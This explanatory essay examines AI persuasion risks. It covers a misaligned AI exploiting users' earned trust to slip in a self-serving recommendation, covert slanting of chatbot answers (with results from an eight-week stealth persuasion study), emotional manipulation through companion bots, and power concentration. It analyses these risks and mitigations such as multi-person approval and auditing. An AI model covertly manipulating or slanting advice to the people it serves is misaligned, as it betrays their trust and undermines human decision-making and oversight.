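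*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers AI systems whose goals conflict with those of the people they serve. It argues that the danger comes from well-founded trust rather than anything like a salesman's pitch. Believing the AI would usually be in the user's interest, because the AI would usually be right. An engineer who has accepted 200 sound recommendations has good reason to accept the next one, and checking it would take time, so she may not notice when one recommendation serves another purpose.

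This kind of persuasion requires a good track record, access to the right person and a decision that is hard to check. It doesn't require warmth, a voice or a face, and a dry technical memo may work better than a friendly chat. Other approaches could use emotion, such as exploiting an official's attachment to a companion chatbot, and a ban on warmth would make those harder.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people who must agree matters. Suppose an AI can approach 20 employees and has an independent 5% chance of persuading each one. The 5% is made up, since nobody knows the real figure.

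| Employees who must agree | Chance that the AI persuades enough of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |

If an AI needs to persuade only one of 20 employees and has a 5% chance with each, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A low success rate can therefore be dangerous when any one of many people could help. Requiring two or three approvals reduces the danger a great deal, whatever style the AI writes in. The calculation leaves out the chance that an employee who refuses may report the attempt. It also assumes that employees decide independently, but employees who all trust the same AI might make the same mistake.

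No direct evidence shows how likely this is. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Costello, Lin, Chen and their colleagues recruited members of the public, mostly online, and none tested high-stakes decisions by officials or professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the £1 donation in their own study as low-stakes, and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when people have much more to lose. The consultants in the research that MIT Sloan described were professionals, but their decisions did not involve handing over control of anything.

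There are reasons to expect more resistance from such people. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was still a leading model, also argues that people evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so we should not expect a short conversation with an untrusted stranger to change someone's important actions easily. That argument does not cover an assistant that someone has come to trust after a year of good advice.

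Political leaders have also long relied on biased advisers, usually without disaster. They can ask a second adviser who disagrees, and often understand the question well enough to judge between them. That protection would weaken if both advisers consulted the same AI, or if events moved too fast for anyone to follow without the AI's help.

### Tilting advice across many conversations

A company could also instruct its chatbot to favour one side slightly whenever a subject came up. Each conversation might have only a tiny effect, but the company would already have millions of users and would not need to persuade anyone to reply. In the town with the disputed speed limit, an assistant could mention that slower roads are safer whenever it helped someone plan a commute.

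*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested AI persuasion on 3,160 registered American voters. They first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation.

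After five weeks, only a third of these participants had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Over the whole period, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

The hidden effort moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), about a tenth of the 0.36 that one open conversation produced. Yes-or-no support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point with the hidden effort and 21 with the open conversation. The hidden mentions of the policy may have been too brief to have much effect, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words naming the policy in the open one. But people likely to see more of these mentions were no more persuaded.

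These results look reassuring, but the sceptics' own point about exposure makes them less so. Suppose that half of an electorate uses an assistant with a hidden slant, while a rival campaign gets 1% of voters to have an open conversation:

- hidden slant: 0.50 × 0.034 = 0.017 standard deviations
- open conversations: 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036 standard deviations

The hidden slant would have nearly five times the total effect, even though it is far less persuasive per person. Both effects are very small, and the figure for the hidden slant depends on an estimate that could be close to zero. But the comparison suggests that whoever runs a popular assistant has an advantage in reach over whoever has to buy attention.

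A slanted answer could have a larger effect when the user raises the subject. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers asked people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a balanced account or a more positive one. The positive version shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The participants were not looking for an argument, and the assistant mainly changed the balance of what it told them.

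Selective disclosure works even in flat, unemotional prose. The experimental platform offered a voice mode, but the method did not depend on it. Requiring plain text would therefore barely reduce this kind of influence.

Detecting a slant is a better protection. People with the slanted assistant rated it about 0.12 standard deviations more biased than others rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. A slant must also appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes.

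Ordinary use might produce a smaller effect than the experiment did, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which views should be easy to move. But a company willing to take more risks might produce a larger effect, because the assistant had instructions to be restrained, the researchers did not train it to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive content.

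For a small slant to cause a catastrophe rather than just win a few seats, it would have to tip a decision that is hard to undo, such as a vote to remove limits on a government's power, or build up over many years. Eight weeks of data can't rule out slow accumulation, but the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

### A lasting advantage for whoever controls the model

If AI wins contests of persuasion, power may move towards the people who control it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Governments, companies and campaigns with the most money could get the best systems and win arguments against rivals with a stronger case. Or, if everyone could use the same systems, the companies that built them could decide which positions those systems argue for.

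Cheap persuasion could also spread power. A residents' group on Mill Road that can't afford a professional campaigner could use the same chatbot as a national motoring organisation. If both sides used it, much of the effect might cancel out.

Clark argues in *Import AI 462* that society should decide who has access to the most persuasive AI systems. Leaving the decision to the market would probably make advertising and marketing far more effective. Giving access only to governments would concentrate power in them, which Clark considers especially dangerous where a regime could use the systems to stay in office.

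An advantage based only on a better model might not last. Hackenburg and colleagues began their 2025 experiments concerned that larger models would give powerful actors a substantial persuasive lead. But extra training made a small open-source model more persuasive, which suggests that rivals could catch up cheaply.

A competitor can copy a model more easily than it can win over the model's users. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an assistant so reliable about everyday matters that people trust it over their friends on questions they can't check. They let it summarise the news and find it inconvenient to switch to another product. The assistant doesn't have to change anyone's mind permanently in one conversation, because people come back before the effect wears off. This would make the ten-month follow-up much less reassuring.

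Such an assistant gains its position by being useful, so it needs neither affection nor a voice. A ban on warmth and personas would do much more against the essay's separate possibility, a companion that forms an emotional bond with the user, much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The essay gives each a 30% chance of being technically possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods. Its author calls these numbers "very made-up" and judges the threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that pursue power for themselves.

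The worst outcome in the essay is an ideology that uses AI to retain its followers and their children so well that a society can no longer correct its mistakes. An authoritarian government could pursue this with plain text in schools and news summaries, especially if it could also block other sources. The case for this outcome rests almost entirely on argument, with little empirical evidence.

There is better evidence that a company can change what its chatbot tells people. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims had nothing to do with the questions. A company that only slanted relevant answers, using a neutral tone and accurate facts, would be much harder to catch.
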